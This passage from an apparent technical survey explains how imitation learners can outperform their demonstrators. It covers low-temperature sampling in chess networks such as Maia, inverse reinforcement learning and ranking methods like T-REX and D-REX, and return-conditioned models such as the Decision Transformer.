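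The entropy measurement is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence. It has only three data points, one for each rating cap. The positions common enough to measure come mostly from openings and endgames. Entropy also counts disagreement between equally good moves, which a vote can't turn into better play.

All three networks ended up with ratings near 1500, regardless of which players' games they were trained on. Another explanation may be that this is about as well as a network of this size can play without being given the board position. Training the same network on stronger players' games would distinguish between the two explanations.

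Results for Badanin's network suggest that capacity can matter when a network learns from strong players. The network has 210 million parameters, learned from 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or more, and always plays its top move. Further training on the games of players rated 2200 or more raised its rating against Stockfish by only 53 points, from 1837 to 1890. These ratings use Stockfish's own scale, so they can't show whether the network outplays the Lichess players it learned from. Proposition 1 and the voting argument both start from a network that has fully matched the players it learned from. Badanin's network probably hasn't, because it gained so little from training on better players' games.

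### The result at the end of each record

The game records in the experiment end with "1-0" if White won, "0-1" if Black won, or "1/2-1/2" for a draw. Zhang and colleagues state that the network saw the moves and the outcome. But in *Transcendence*, a blog post on the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) write that it received no reward information. A result label is a goal signal, so the data did contain one, though that leaves open what a network could do with it.

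The network predicts each character from the ones before it. The probability that it gives to a complete record is therefore

$$p(\text{moves}) \times p(\text{result} \mid \text{moves})$$

and the result enters only the second factor. The move probabilities that minimise the loss are the same whether the result line is there or not. During play, moreover, the network has no result to go by, because the game isn't over. (With the result at the start of each record, a user could ask for the moves of a winner, which is the subject of a later section.)

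The result label could still help indirectly, because the network uses the same weights to predict results and moves. Learning to predict results may give it features that help it predict the moves of people who want to win. This help is probably small, since the result takes up only a few characters in a record several hundred characters long. Nothing in the data marks "1-0" as something for White to aim at. Training a second network on the same games without their results would measure the effect. The comparison between temperatures doesn't depend on this effect, because it used the same trained network at every temperature.

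### Maia, an earlier case

Zhang and Malach say that their main inspiration was Maia, a set of nine networks from 2020 built to predict human players' moves, not to beat them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports that each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in a narrow band of ratings, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Each network also learned to predict who would win, so Maia too had results in its training data. When playing, Maia makes the move it rates most likely, without searching ahead. Adding a search cut its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, although most chess engines get their strength from search.

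Taking the most likely move is the zero-temperature rule, and as expected, it made the network stronger than the players it learned from. According to Zhang and Malach, the network trained only on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently reached about 1500. The Maia team, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, had also noticed this effect. They write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the level of its training games, and that facing the lowest one is like facing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

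A bot's advantage over the players it copies seems to shrink as those players get better. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a Lichess user's blog post, found that the bots trained on the 1100 and 1900 bands were within 200 rating points of each other. If the lower bot was near 1500, the higher one was at most about 1700 and weaker than the people it copied, which contradicts the team's claim about every Maia. Lichess ratings vary with the speed of play and over time, so this is only weak evidence. But it fits McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's finding that even the 1100 and 1900 networks choose the same move in 65% of positions. Weaker and stronger players often have the same most common move, and much of the difference between them lies in how often they play something else.

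Maia also shows that many mistakes remain even when a model always plays the move it considers most likely. Anderson and colleagues give an example in which a player made a tempting but wrong pawn move. The networks trained on players rated below about 1500 all predict that move, and since they play what they predict, they would all make the same mistake. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In those positions, lowering the temperature far enough makes the blunder certain.

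*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, a successor to the original Maia. Despite the paper's title, the model's architecture is unrelated to that of the ChessFormer networks. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. It also takes both players' ratings as input, so a user can ask for the moves of a stronger player. A rating is a goal signal because it summarises past wins and losses. If such a network plays well when given a high rating, its strong play is partly due to that signal.

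### Selection and generalization

An imitator can outperform its teachers through denoising, the cancelling out of scattered mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two other ways, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, they built an imaginary world from a web of facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", replacing the names with invented ones so that no language model could know the answers in advance. Simulated experts with partial knowledge then wrote sentences about this world, and a language model trained on those sentences had to complete the facts.

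In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its top answer got over 80% right. When it instead sampled from its learned probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. On a typical fact, 80 of the 100 experts were wrong, but their answers were spread over many alternatives, while the 20 who knew the fact all gave the same answer.

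Selection drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to comment on everything. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90% of questions right in their own field and 10% in the other's, so on a balanced test each scores 50%. If each of them writes 80% of the answers in their own field, a model that reproduces the mixture will be right with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

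It beats both of them without any change of temperature. Proposition 1 doesn't forbid this, because its proof gives every expert the same weight in every position. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a gain of this kind requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where *rₓ*(*a*) is the reward that *a* earns on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that an answer to *x* in the data came from *a*. People have to write more where they know more than the other person. In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues split the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model came close to perfect accuracy. The experts' choice of what to write about acts as a filter on the data, and that filter favours correct answers. Chess offers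 less room for it, because a player has to move in every position that comes up, though players do choose openings they know.

In generalization, no single expert knows the answer. For example, one expert knows which country a person was born in, another knows that country's capital, and the model has to name the capital of the person's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. The model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined facts from different experts, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names appear together. More varied phrasing of the separate facts raised its score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%. They note that writing down the country first turns the problem back into selection,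 because some expert knows each half.

Even these answers follow from facts that the experts had already written down. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture "skill discovery". Zhang and colleagues claim only that their chess result shows the removal of errors, and they offer no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not. Silver and Sutton gave new theorems and scientific discoveries as examples of what imitation can't reach, and these experiments don't address either.

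### Estimating who is good

A vote treats all players alike, though a learner that knows who made each move can do better. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, gave their learner the recorded actions and a label for each demonstrator, but no rewards, results or rankings. Their method assumes that all the demonstrators share one good policy π* and depart from it only by acting at random. Demonstrator *i* then takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

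$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of possible actions and ρᵢ(*s*), between 0 and 1, is that person's expertise in that state. Training adjusts π* and all the expertise values together until they predict the recorded actions as well as possible. The program then acts on π* alone.

In a position with six possible moves, a player with an expertise of 0.8 would find the best move 83% of the time, and a player with an expertise of 0.2 would find it 33% of the time. A plain clone trained equally on both would find it 58% of the time. The joint method can fit both players' records with a single policy π* that always makes the best move, plus a different amount of noise for each player. Other combinations of policy and noise may fit equally well, and Beliaev and colleagues need further conditions to prove that the answer is unique.

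They tested the method on a simulated agent that had to complete three small tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted almost at random in the others. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, and the learned policy scored 0.70. The advantage depended on the demonstrators being bad at different things. When each demonstrator acted correctly half the time on the tasks it hadn't mastered, the best demonstrator scored 0.90 and the learned policy scored 0.86.

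Beliaev and colleagues tested their method on chess endgames with only kings and pawns, sorting the players into five groups by rating. The method was not given the order of the groups or any results, but it ranked the groups correctly. Its estimates rose from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost tied. The researchers did not expect it to learn to play these endgames well, because the task is hard to learn from records alone.

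It can do this because it assumes that mistakes are random. It rates players as more expert the more closely they follow π*, the policy that best explains everyone's moves. If most of the group fell for the same trap, π* would include falling for it, and the few players who avoided it would be rated less skilled. If all the players were trying to lose, those who lost most reliably would be rated the most expert.

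### A crowd that wants to win

Lowering the temperature can even make a program look as if it has started to pursue a goal. The heap-game clone's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness rises from low to the maximum, although the network is unchanged. The new score describes the program's behaviour accurately, because the program now makes the winning move every time.

The ChessFormer experiment shows that a predictor can outplay every one of its demonstrators when their mistakes differ enough. It doesn't settle whether the networks pursue winning in a stronger sense, because Zhang and colleagues measured strength in ordinary games. They did not change the objective, or block a network's usual plan to see whether it would find another. The same question arises in later work on sharpening the outputs of language models, which a section below discusses.

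Zhang and Malach explain the effect with a story about Ben, who has never played chess. He plays in front of an audience of 1000-rated players, who shout out moves on each of his turns, and he plays the loudest one. Most of the audience avoids any given blunder, so Ben plays better than any of them could alone. Everyone in the story wants Ben to win. If they all shouted moves meant to make him lose, the same rule would make him lose more reliably than any of them could alone.

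## Learners that work out the goal from the demonstrations

Ben plays well without ever learning what his audience wants. A learner that worked out the demonstrators' goal could pursue it directly, and would have no reason to repeat their mistakes, even those that most of them share. Researchers have been trying to build such learners for more than twenty years. Their methods differ mainly in what a person has to specify about the goal before learning starts.

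### What plain copying guarantees

Early theory about copying was concerned with how much worse a clone performs than the expert it copies. A clone trains on positions that the expert reached. When it plays for itself, a mistake can take it into positions that the expert never reached. It has no examples to follow there, so it is likely to make more mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit on this damage that Ross and Bagnell had already proved. Suppose that a task has *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that *J*(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π. If the clone π̂ departs from the expert π* with probability ε in the positions that the expert reaches, then

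$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*T* is squared because an error can happen at any of the *T* steps and can then spoil all the steps after it. A clone that errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers from its first error spoils, on average, about 7 steps of a 40-step task and about 25 steps of an 80-step task. Doubling the length therefore spoils about three and a half times as many steps. If the clone recovered from each error at once, it would spoil an average of 0.4 steps of the shorter task and 0.8 of the longer one.

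Ross and colleagues reduce the damage by asking the expert for corrections. In their method, DAgger, the current clone plays, the expert says what he would have done in each position it reached, and the clone trains again on all the data so far. The bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where ε is now the error rate in the positions that the clone itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For a driver who has drifted towards the kerb, *u* is small. If even the expert can't rescue the position, *u* can be as large as *T* and the corrections bring no improvement in the bound. The method outperformed earlier ones at a kart-racing game, with a person as the expert, and at Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

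Corrections should also help a clone pass the behavioural test for pursuit, because the expert has shown it how to recover from bad positions it got itself into. But the clone is still trained only on the expert's choices.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the squared term often disappears without any corrections. The older analysis counted wrong actions, whereas Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss that most cloning uses in practice. Over a whole game, this loss adds up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone gives to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Training therefore pulls the clone towards the expert's whole games as well as single moves. If the expert never chooses at random, and the clone uses one policy at every step, its shortfall after *n* recorded games is at most of the order of

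$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where *R* is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among, one of which must be the expert's. The length of the game does not appear. In a game with a single reward at the end, *R* stays at 1 however long the game lasts. When every step can earn a reward, *R* grows with the length, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

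Foster and colleagues also prove that corrections can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies. If the expert chooses actions at random, the clone's shortfall can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless it is possible to recover from a bad action. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

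All these results compare the clone with its expert, and Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is any good. The bound of Ross and Bagnell even works in reverse. It holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so it also holds if every cost *c* becomes 1 − *c*, and then it reads

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\pi^*) - T^2\varepsilon$$

A clone that rarely departs from its expert therefore can't do much better than the expert either. (The gains from averaging many players came from a low temperature, which makes a program depart from most of them.) The clone doesn't need to be told the goal, and the guarantee doesn't involve one.

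### Matching the expert's totals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from someone's behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proposes it for tasks such as driving. Good drivers can't write down exactly how they weigh speed against distance from the next car, but they can demonstrate how they drive.

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward in each state *s* is a weighted sum of known features φ(*s*), such as whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. The driver's weights *w* are unknown. For any policy π, the learner can add up how much of each feature it collects:

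$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big], \qquad V(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and *V*(π) is the policy's total reward. Two policies with the same feature totals μ earn the same reward under every set of weights. A learner that matches the driver's totals therefore performs as well as the driver, even without knowing what the driver wanted.

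To find such a policy, the program starts from a random one. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until, for any choice of weights, at least one policy in the collection does nearly as well as the expert. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes close to the expert's totals.

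One of the researchers drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, and the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The program imitated both. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one, although the theory does not guarantee that the weights mean anything. In all the driving experiments, a person inspected the policies the program found and picked one, so human preferences could also have influenced the results at that step.

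Abbeel and Ng listed the features by hand but didn't specify whether each one was good or bad. The program inferred that from the driver's demonstrations. Its guarantee is about matching the driver, so if the driver drives poorly, the program will too.

### Telling the learner which features are good

Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* removed this ceiling by defining every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. The true weights are still unknown, but this added information means that none of them can be negative. They also add up to 1.

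Suppose that an expert earns totals of 0.5 and 0.5 on two such features, and that another policy earns 0.7 and 0.6. The other policy's advantage is

$$0.2\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 = 0.1 + 0.1\,w_1 \ge 0.1$$

It gains at least 0.1 whatever the weights are. Nobody needs to know what the expert cared about more.

Syed and Schapire turn the search for such policies into a game. The learner chooses a policy ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert *E*:

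$$v^* = \max_\psi \min_w \big[\,w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(E)\,\big]$$

The value *v*\* can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert under those weights.

The learner may also mix policies by picking one at random before it starts. Suppose a third policy earns 0.6 and 0.75. On its own, it also guarantees a gain of only 0.1. But a learner that picks the 0.7 and 0.6 policy 60% of the time and the third policy 40% of the time gains 0.16 on both features, and therefore under any weights. In each round, the algorithm increases the relative weight of the features on which the latest policy trails the expert, then finds the best policy for the new weights. The final result is an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds.

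They tested the method on a simulated highway with three features. Speed counted as good, and collisions and leaving the road counted as bad. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The table gives collisions and departures from the road per second.

| | Speed | Collisions | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
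| Copy by matching totals | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Copy by matching totals | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method with no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

The game method clearly outperformed both experts. But it did no better with the bad expert than with no expert at all, so the good driving came from the definitions of the features. The bad expert wanted collisions, but the program avoided them because it followed the goal that Syed and Schapire gave it instead of working out the expert's.

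They also show that the guaranteed gain disappears without this information. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether each feature is good or bad, and so includes both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then put all the weight on the negative of the first feature, which makes the policy that earned 0.7 worse than the expert by 0.2. The only way to be no worse under every weighting is to match the expert exactly, so *v*\* falls to zero and the program goes back to copying. The guaranteed gain in the two-feature example depended entirely on two yes-or-no facts that a person had supplied.

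### Learning a reward from a ranking

Some goals are hard to break into features with known signs, but a person can often say which of two attempts went better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on such comparisons. It trains a neural network to give each state a reward *r̂*(*s*), so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If demonstration *j* ranks above demonstration *i*, training increases the probability

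$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{\exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s) + \exp\sum_{s\in j}\hat r(s)}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning program then practises the task with *r̂* as its reward.

Brown and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To get demonstrations of varying quality, they trained a program on the true reward, saved a copy every 5 steps of its 500-step training, and recorded a 1,000-step run from each copy. They kept only the worst 9 to 40 runs, depending on the test, and ranked these by their true scores. They then trained the reward networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts, labelled only with which excerpt came from the better run. Across these tasks and a set of Atari games, the resulting programs often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method also worked when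 some of the rankings were wrong.

A learner given ranked demonstrations can surpass its demonstrators because the ranking shows which way performance improves. If three runs cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the longer runs rank higher, a reward of one point per metre fits this order and keeps rising beyond 3 metres. The extrapolation isn't certain, because a reward that peaks at 3 metres and then falls fits the same order. Brown and colleagues credit the large number of comparisons for keeping the learned reward sensible outside the data.

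Sutton's objection that an imitator has no better or worse move doesn't apply to T-REX, because the program practises until it finds actions that earn a high inferred reward. It therefore pursues something, at least on this task, but the person who ranks the runs decides what. If someone reversed every comparison, the network would fit the reversed comparisons equally well with −*r̂*, and the robot would learn to do badly. The walking robots' rewards also included a standard penalty for using too much force, though a program trained on this penalty alone did not learn to move forward.

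Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove when a learned reward is certain to be good enough. Let *V*\* be the best possible total reward and *V*(*D*) the demonstrator's. Let *d* be the largest difference between the learner's feature totals and those of the best policy, and let *e* be the largest error in the learned reward in any state. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, the learner beats the demonstrator whenever

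$$V^* - V(D) > d + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The demonstrator has to leave enough room for improvement to cover the learner's own errors. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.001 per state uses up 0.2 of that room. Comparisons are so useful for reducing the error because, under the same kind of reward, seven random ones would be enough to rule out 99% of the candidate weights, though drawing them would require knowing the true reward.

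D-REX makes its own ranking. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with increasing random noise added to its actions. It ranks every run with less noise above every run with more, and T-REX learns a reward from these rankings. If a clone of a careful driver hits more cars as the noise increases, the learned reward will count collisions as bad. D-REX, too, significantly outperformed its demonstrators on simulated robots and Atari games.

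Brown and colleagues say that D-REX is the first method to do this without extra supervision, such as rewards or human preferences. Instead of human rankings, it relies on the assumption that the demonstrator does better than random and that noise makes play worse. It can therefore rank bad behaviour above good. If the demonstrator is Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, noise should make the clone hit fewer cars. D-REX would then label the safer runs as worse, learn a reward for collisions, and train a policy to hit cars.

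The assumption can also fail with well-meaning demonstrators. If most chess players fall for the same trap, their clone will tend to fall for it too, and a little noise could improve its play because some random moves avoid the trap. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that in more complex domains, play may not get steadily worse as noise is added. It proposes a method that instead estimates how expert different parts of the data are, much as Beliaev and colleagues did with groups of chess players. It also notes that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before the program starts practising. Practice can then take the program to states that no demonstration covered, where the reward may be wrong.

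### Why behaviour alone can't settle the goal

These methods need assumptions because many goals explain the same behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* worked out the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy then earns the same total reward.

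It usually contains much else besides. Suppose that a driver could have earned totals of 0.7 and 0.2 on two features, or 0.3 and 0.6, but chose a policy that earns 0.5 and 0.5. If this was the best choice for his weights, then

$$0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 \ge 0.7w_1 + 0.2w_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2 \ge 0.3w_1 + 0.6w_2$$

Positive weights satisfy both conditions whenever *w*₂ lies between two-thirds of *w*₁ and twice *w*₁. Watching him make the same choice for another year would not narrow this range, but changing his circumstances could. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and Singh that a fairly small number of demonstrations can resolve this kind of ambiguity if actions have different consequences in each one. A tester who blocks a player's usual winning move uses the same idea.

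So far the driver has been rational. A harder problem appears when the learner has to work out both what the demonstrator wants and how well he pursues it. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann pointed out that the same behaviour fits a rational player who wants to win and a perfectly perverse player who wants to lose. If *V* with subscript *R* is a policy's total under reward *R*, then

$$\arg\max_\pi V_R(\pi) = \arg\min_\pi V_{-R}(\pi)$$

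The left side is what a player does who wants *R* and always succeeds. The right side is what a player does who wants the opposite and always fails as badly as possible. They make the same moves in every position, so changing the circumstances doesn't help here. Nor does a preference for simple explanations help much, because the two accounts differ only by a couple of minus signs. (People trying to lose one version of the counter game and people trying to win the other were also impossible to tell apart, but all of them were rational.)

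The difference matters once a program acts on its conclusion, because it will try to win if it takes the player to be rational and try to lose if it takes him to be perverse.

In practice nobody takes the perverse player seriously. People routinely guess each other's goals by assuming that others mostly do what gets them what they want, and they are usually right. Abbeel and Ng likewise assume that the expert is trying to maximise a reward, though not necessarily succeeding. This assumption is reasonable for drivers and chess players, but it is a fact about people that the designer adds to the records.

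The methods' assumptions are easiest to compare when the demonstrator really is trying to lose.

| Method | What a person supplies about the goal | Likely result if the demonstrator tries to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with or without corrections | Only the choice of expert | Loses about as often as the demonstrator |
| Matching feature totals | A list of features that may matter | Loses about as often as the demonstrator |
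| Game over feature weights | The list, and which features are good | Tries to win |
| T-REX | A ranking of the demonstrations | Tries to win, if the person ranking them prefers wins |
| D-REX | The assumption that noise makes play worse | Tries to lose, and may become better at it than the demonstrator |

### Learning from correct answers

A learner may not need to work out the goal if it only has to do as well as its demonstrator. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study this for questions with many correct answers, such as a mathematics problem whose solution people can write in millions of ways. The learner sees one correct answer to each training question and never sees a score. Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model is in this situation during supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from good answers written by experts.

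The usual way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which maximises the likelihood of the experts' answers. This works if the expert's policy belongs to a small known set. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the standard of correctness belongs to a small known set. This is a weaker assumption, because experts who agree on what is correct may still write their answers in many different ways.

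They prove that maximising likelihood can then fail badly. Suppose there are 20 possible answers and two candidate standards. The true standard accepts 11 answers and the false one accepts 10, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that answer. Suppose also that the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers a standard accepts. The demonstrator's answer then has a probability of 1/11 under the true standard and 1/10 under the false one, so maximum likelihood picks the false standard. As a result, the model answers correctly only one time in ten, however much data it has.

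This example depends on a restricted set of models. A network that could repeat the demonstrator's favourite answer would always be right. The other counterexample allows very flexible models, but the method fails only on questions missing from the training data, where many answers fit the data equally well and the model may choose a wrong one. The proofs show that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that real language models fail in this way.

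Their own algorithm starts by giving every candidate standard a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the standards that accept each possible answer and produces the answer with the highest total. It then receives the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights.

1. If a standard rejects the demonstrator's answer, its weight drops to zero.
2. If it accepts both answers, its weight stays the same.
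3. If it accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

The learner never finds out whether its own answer was right, yet it makes few mistakes. It chose its answer because no other answer had more weight behind it. So the standards that accept only the learner's answer, which drop to zero, weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrator's, which double. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, the number of standards |*R*|. The true standard never drops out, and each mistake doubles its weight, so after *M* mistakes

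$$2^M \le |R|, \qquad M \le \log_2 |R|$$

With 1,024 candidate standards, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A simple majority vote among the standards not yet ruled out can make more than 500. A modified version of the learner, which may give three answers to each question and needs only one to be correct, makes at most 5.

Joshi and colleagues stress that the learner succeeds without cloning the demonstrator or identifying the true standard. If every answer is correct, for example, the learner can get full marks without any data, even though no amount of data would let it reproduce a particular expert's choices on questions it hasn't seen. The algorithm is closely related to Syed and Schapire's, with candidate standards taking the place of features.

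However, Joshi and colleagues promise only to come close to the demonstrator's performance, a lower target than Syed and Schapire's, which is the expert's performance plus the game value *v*\*. People also have to supply the list of candidate standards, and the bound of 10 mistakes holds only if all the demonstrations are correct.

The practical obstacle is the length of the list of candidates. If the candidates are all the settings of a network with *N* parameters of 32 bits each, the bound on mistakes is 32*N*, which is reasonable. But a direct implementation would have to store a separate weight for each of up to 2³²ᴺ candidates. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to approximate this for a real language model and which set of standards to start with.

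## Sequence models that are told the result

The learners in the last section relied on a person to supply features, rankings or candidate standards. Most games have a simpler goal signal, the recorded result. In the ChessFormer records, the result came only after the last move, too late to guide play. If the result is put first, the network learns which moves tend to follow the word "win", and a user can then get it to play such moves by writing that word before the first move.

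### What asking for a win gains

Suppose that the demonstrators choose equally often between two lines of play, one that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 40%. In 100 games they win 30 with the better line and 20 with the worse one, so the better line accounts for 30 of the 50 wins. Given "win", an accurate predictor therefore picks the better line 60% of the time, and it wins

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

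of its games. The demonstrators win 50%, and a player who always took the better line would win 60%.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the general rule. If β is the demonstrators' policy, a predictor that has learned perfectly follows

$$\pi(a \mid s, \text{win}) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{win} \mid s)}$$

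A move gains probability if it led to a win more often than the demonstrators' average in that position. Let *q* be the chance of winning after each move, and *q̄* its average over the demonstrators' choices. For a single decision, the new chance of winning is then

$$\bar q + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\bar q}$$

In the example the average is 0.5 and the variance 0.01, which gives the gain of 0.02. A variance is never negative, so asking for a win can't make a perfect predictor play worse than its demonstrators. The policy improvement theorem, covered in the next section, extends this result to games of many moves. But asking for a win doesn't help when the moves the demonstrators use are all equally good.

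The program can get closer to 60% by playing new games, recording who won, retraining on those records and conditioning on a win again. Each round multiplies the odds that it plays the better line by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Rounds of asking for a win | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better line chosen | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| Games won | 50% | 52% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 59.7% |

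The improvement needs new results in every round, so information about winning keeps coming from outside the predictor. Sampling at a low temperature would reach a 60% win rate after a single request, because the better line is already the more likely one by then. This fails if the better line starts out rare. If the demonstrators had chosen it only 30% of the time, one request would raise its probability to 39%, and the program would still favor the worse line.

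### Commands in place of rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed building agents that take the desired reward as an input and predict the action, whereas a value function takes an action and predicts the reward. The input serves as a command, such as "get a lot of reward within a certain time."

The training examples are past attempts, labelled with the results they achieved. If an agent moving at random earned 3 points in 10 steps, its moves are a correct example of how to do that. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a working method. The network is given a state and a command, which specifies the desired outcome. It learns how often each action came first in past attempts that started from that state and achieved that outcome. This is ordinary supervised learning,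 although Barto and Dietterich had earlier discussed converting reinforcement learning problems into supervised ones and written that "in general, there is no way to do this".

The agent starts with random play and keeps only its best episodes. After each round of training, the program sets target returns between the average of the top episodes and one standard deviation above it. The agent plays with those targets as commands, adds the new episodes to the stored ones and trains again. Srivastava and colleagues say that the method does not formally maximise expected reward, yet on some tasks it matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. The trained agent may not follow a command to score badly, since it last saw bad episodes early in training.

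Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, removed the rounds of new play and trained a transformer once on a fixed set of records. They wrote each record as

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$$

where *R̂* is the return-to-go, meaning all the reward still to come in that record. The network learns to predict only the actions. In use, a person sets the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If someone asks for 10 points and the program earns 3, its next input asks for 7.

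The paper's clearest test is a small three-room world. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty room, and earns a reward at a door in the last room only if it has the key. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 records of random play, a model that simply imitated them succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. It did far better than the play it learned from, although the only information about success was the number at the front of each record.

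Their results with simulated robots fit the variance formula well. When the data came from a single mediocre policy, the Decision Transformer and a plain clone both averaged 61.4 over three robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Another set of data held everything an agent had done while learning to reach the mediocre level, and on it the Decision Transformer averaged 62.0 and the clone 22.9. Requesting a high return helped when the records contained both good and bad behaviour.

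Chen and colleagues also varied the return they asked for, and on every task the return the program earned rose and fell closely with it. This makes it hard to say that the network pursues winning, since the same weights will play for a high score or a low one depending on the request. Given a request, the program does steer towards an outcome, at least in worlds like those in its records. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could ask for more than the best score in the data, and they take the result as a sign that the network sometimes extrapolates.

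The request does not have to be a score. *RvS* (2021) treats a score and a state to be reached as two kinds of outcome in one framework. In the heap game, each record could start with the name of the player who took the last counter, without saying whether that player won. A network trained on these records could play either version of the game, normal play if asked to take the last counter and misère if asked to make the opponent take it. The goal would then enter only with the request. Later methods allow other kinds of request. Prompt-DT, for example, puts a demonstration of the task in front of the record, according to *DT-JEPA* (2026).

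### Keeping only the best games

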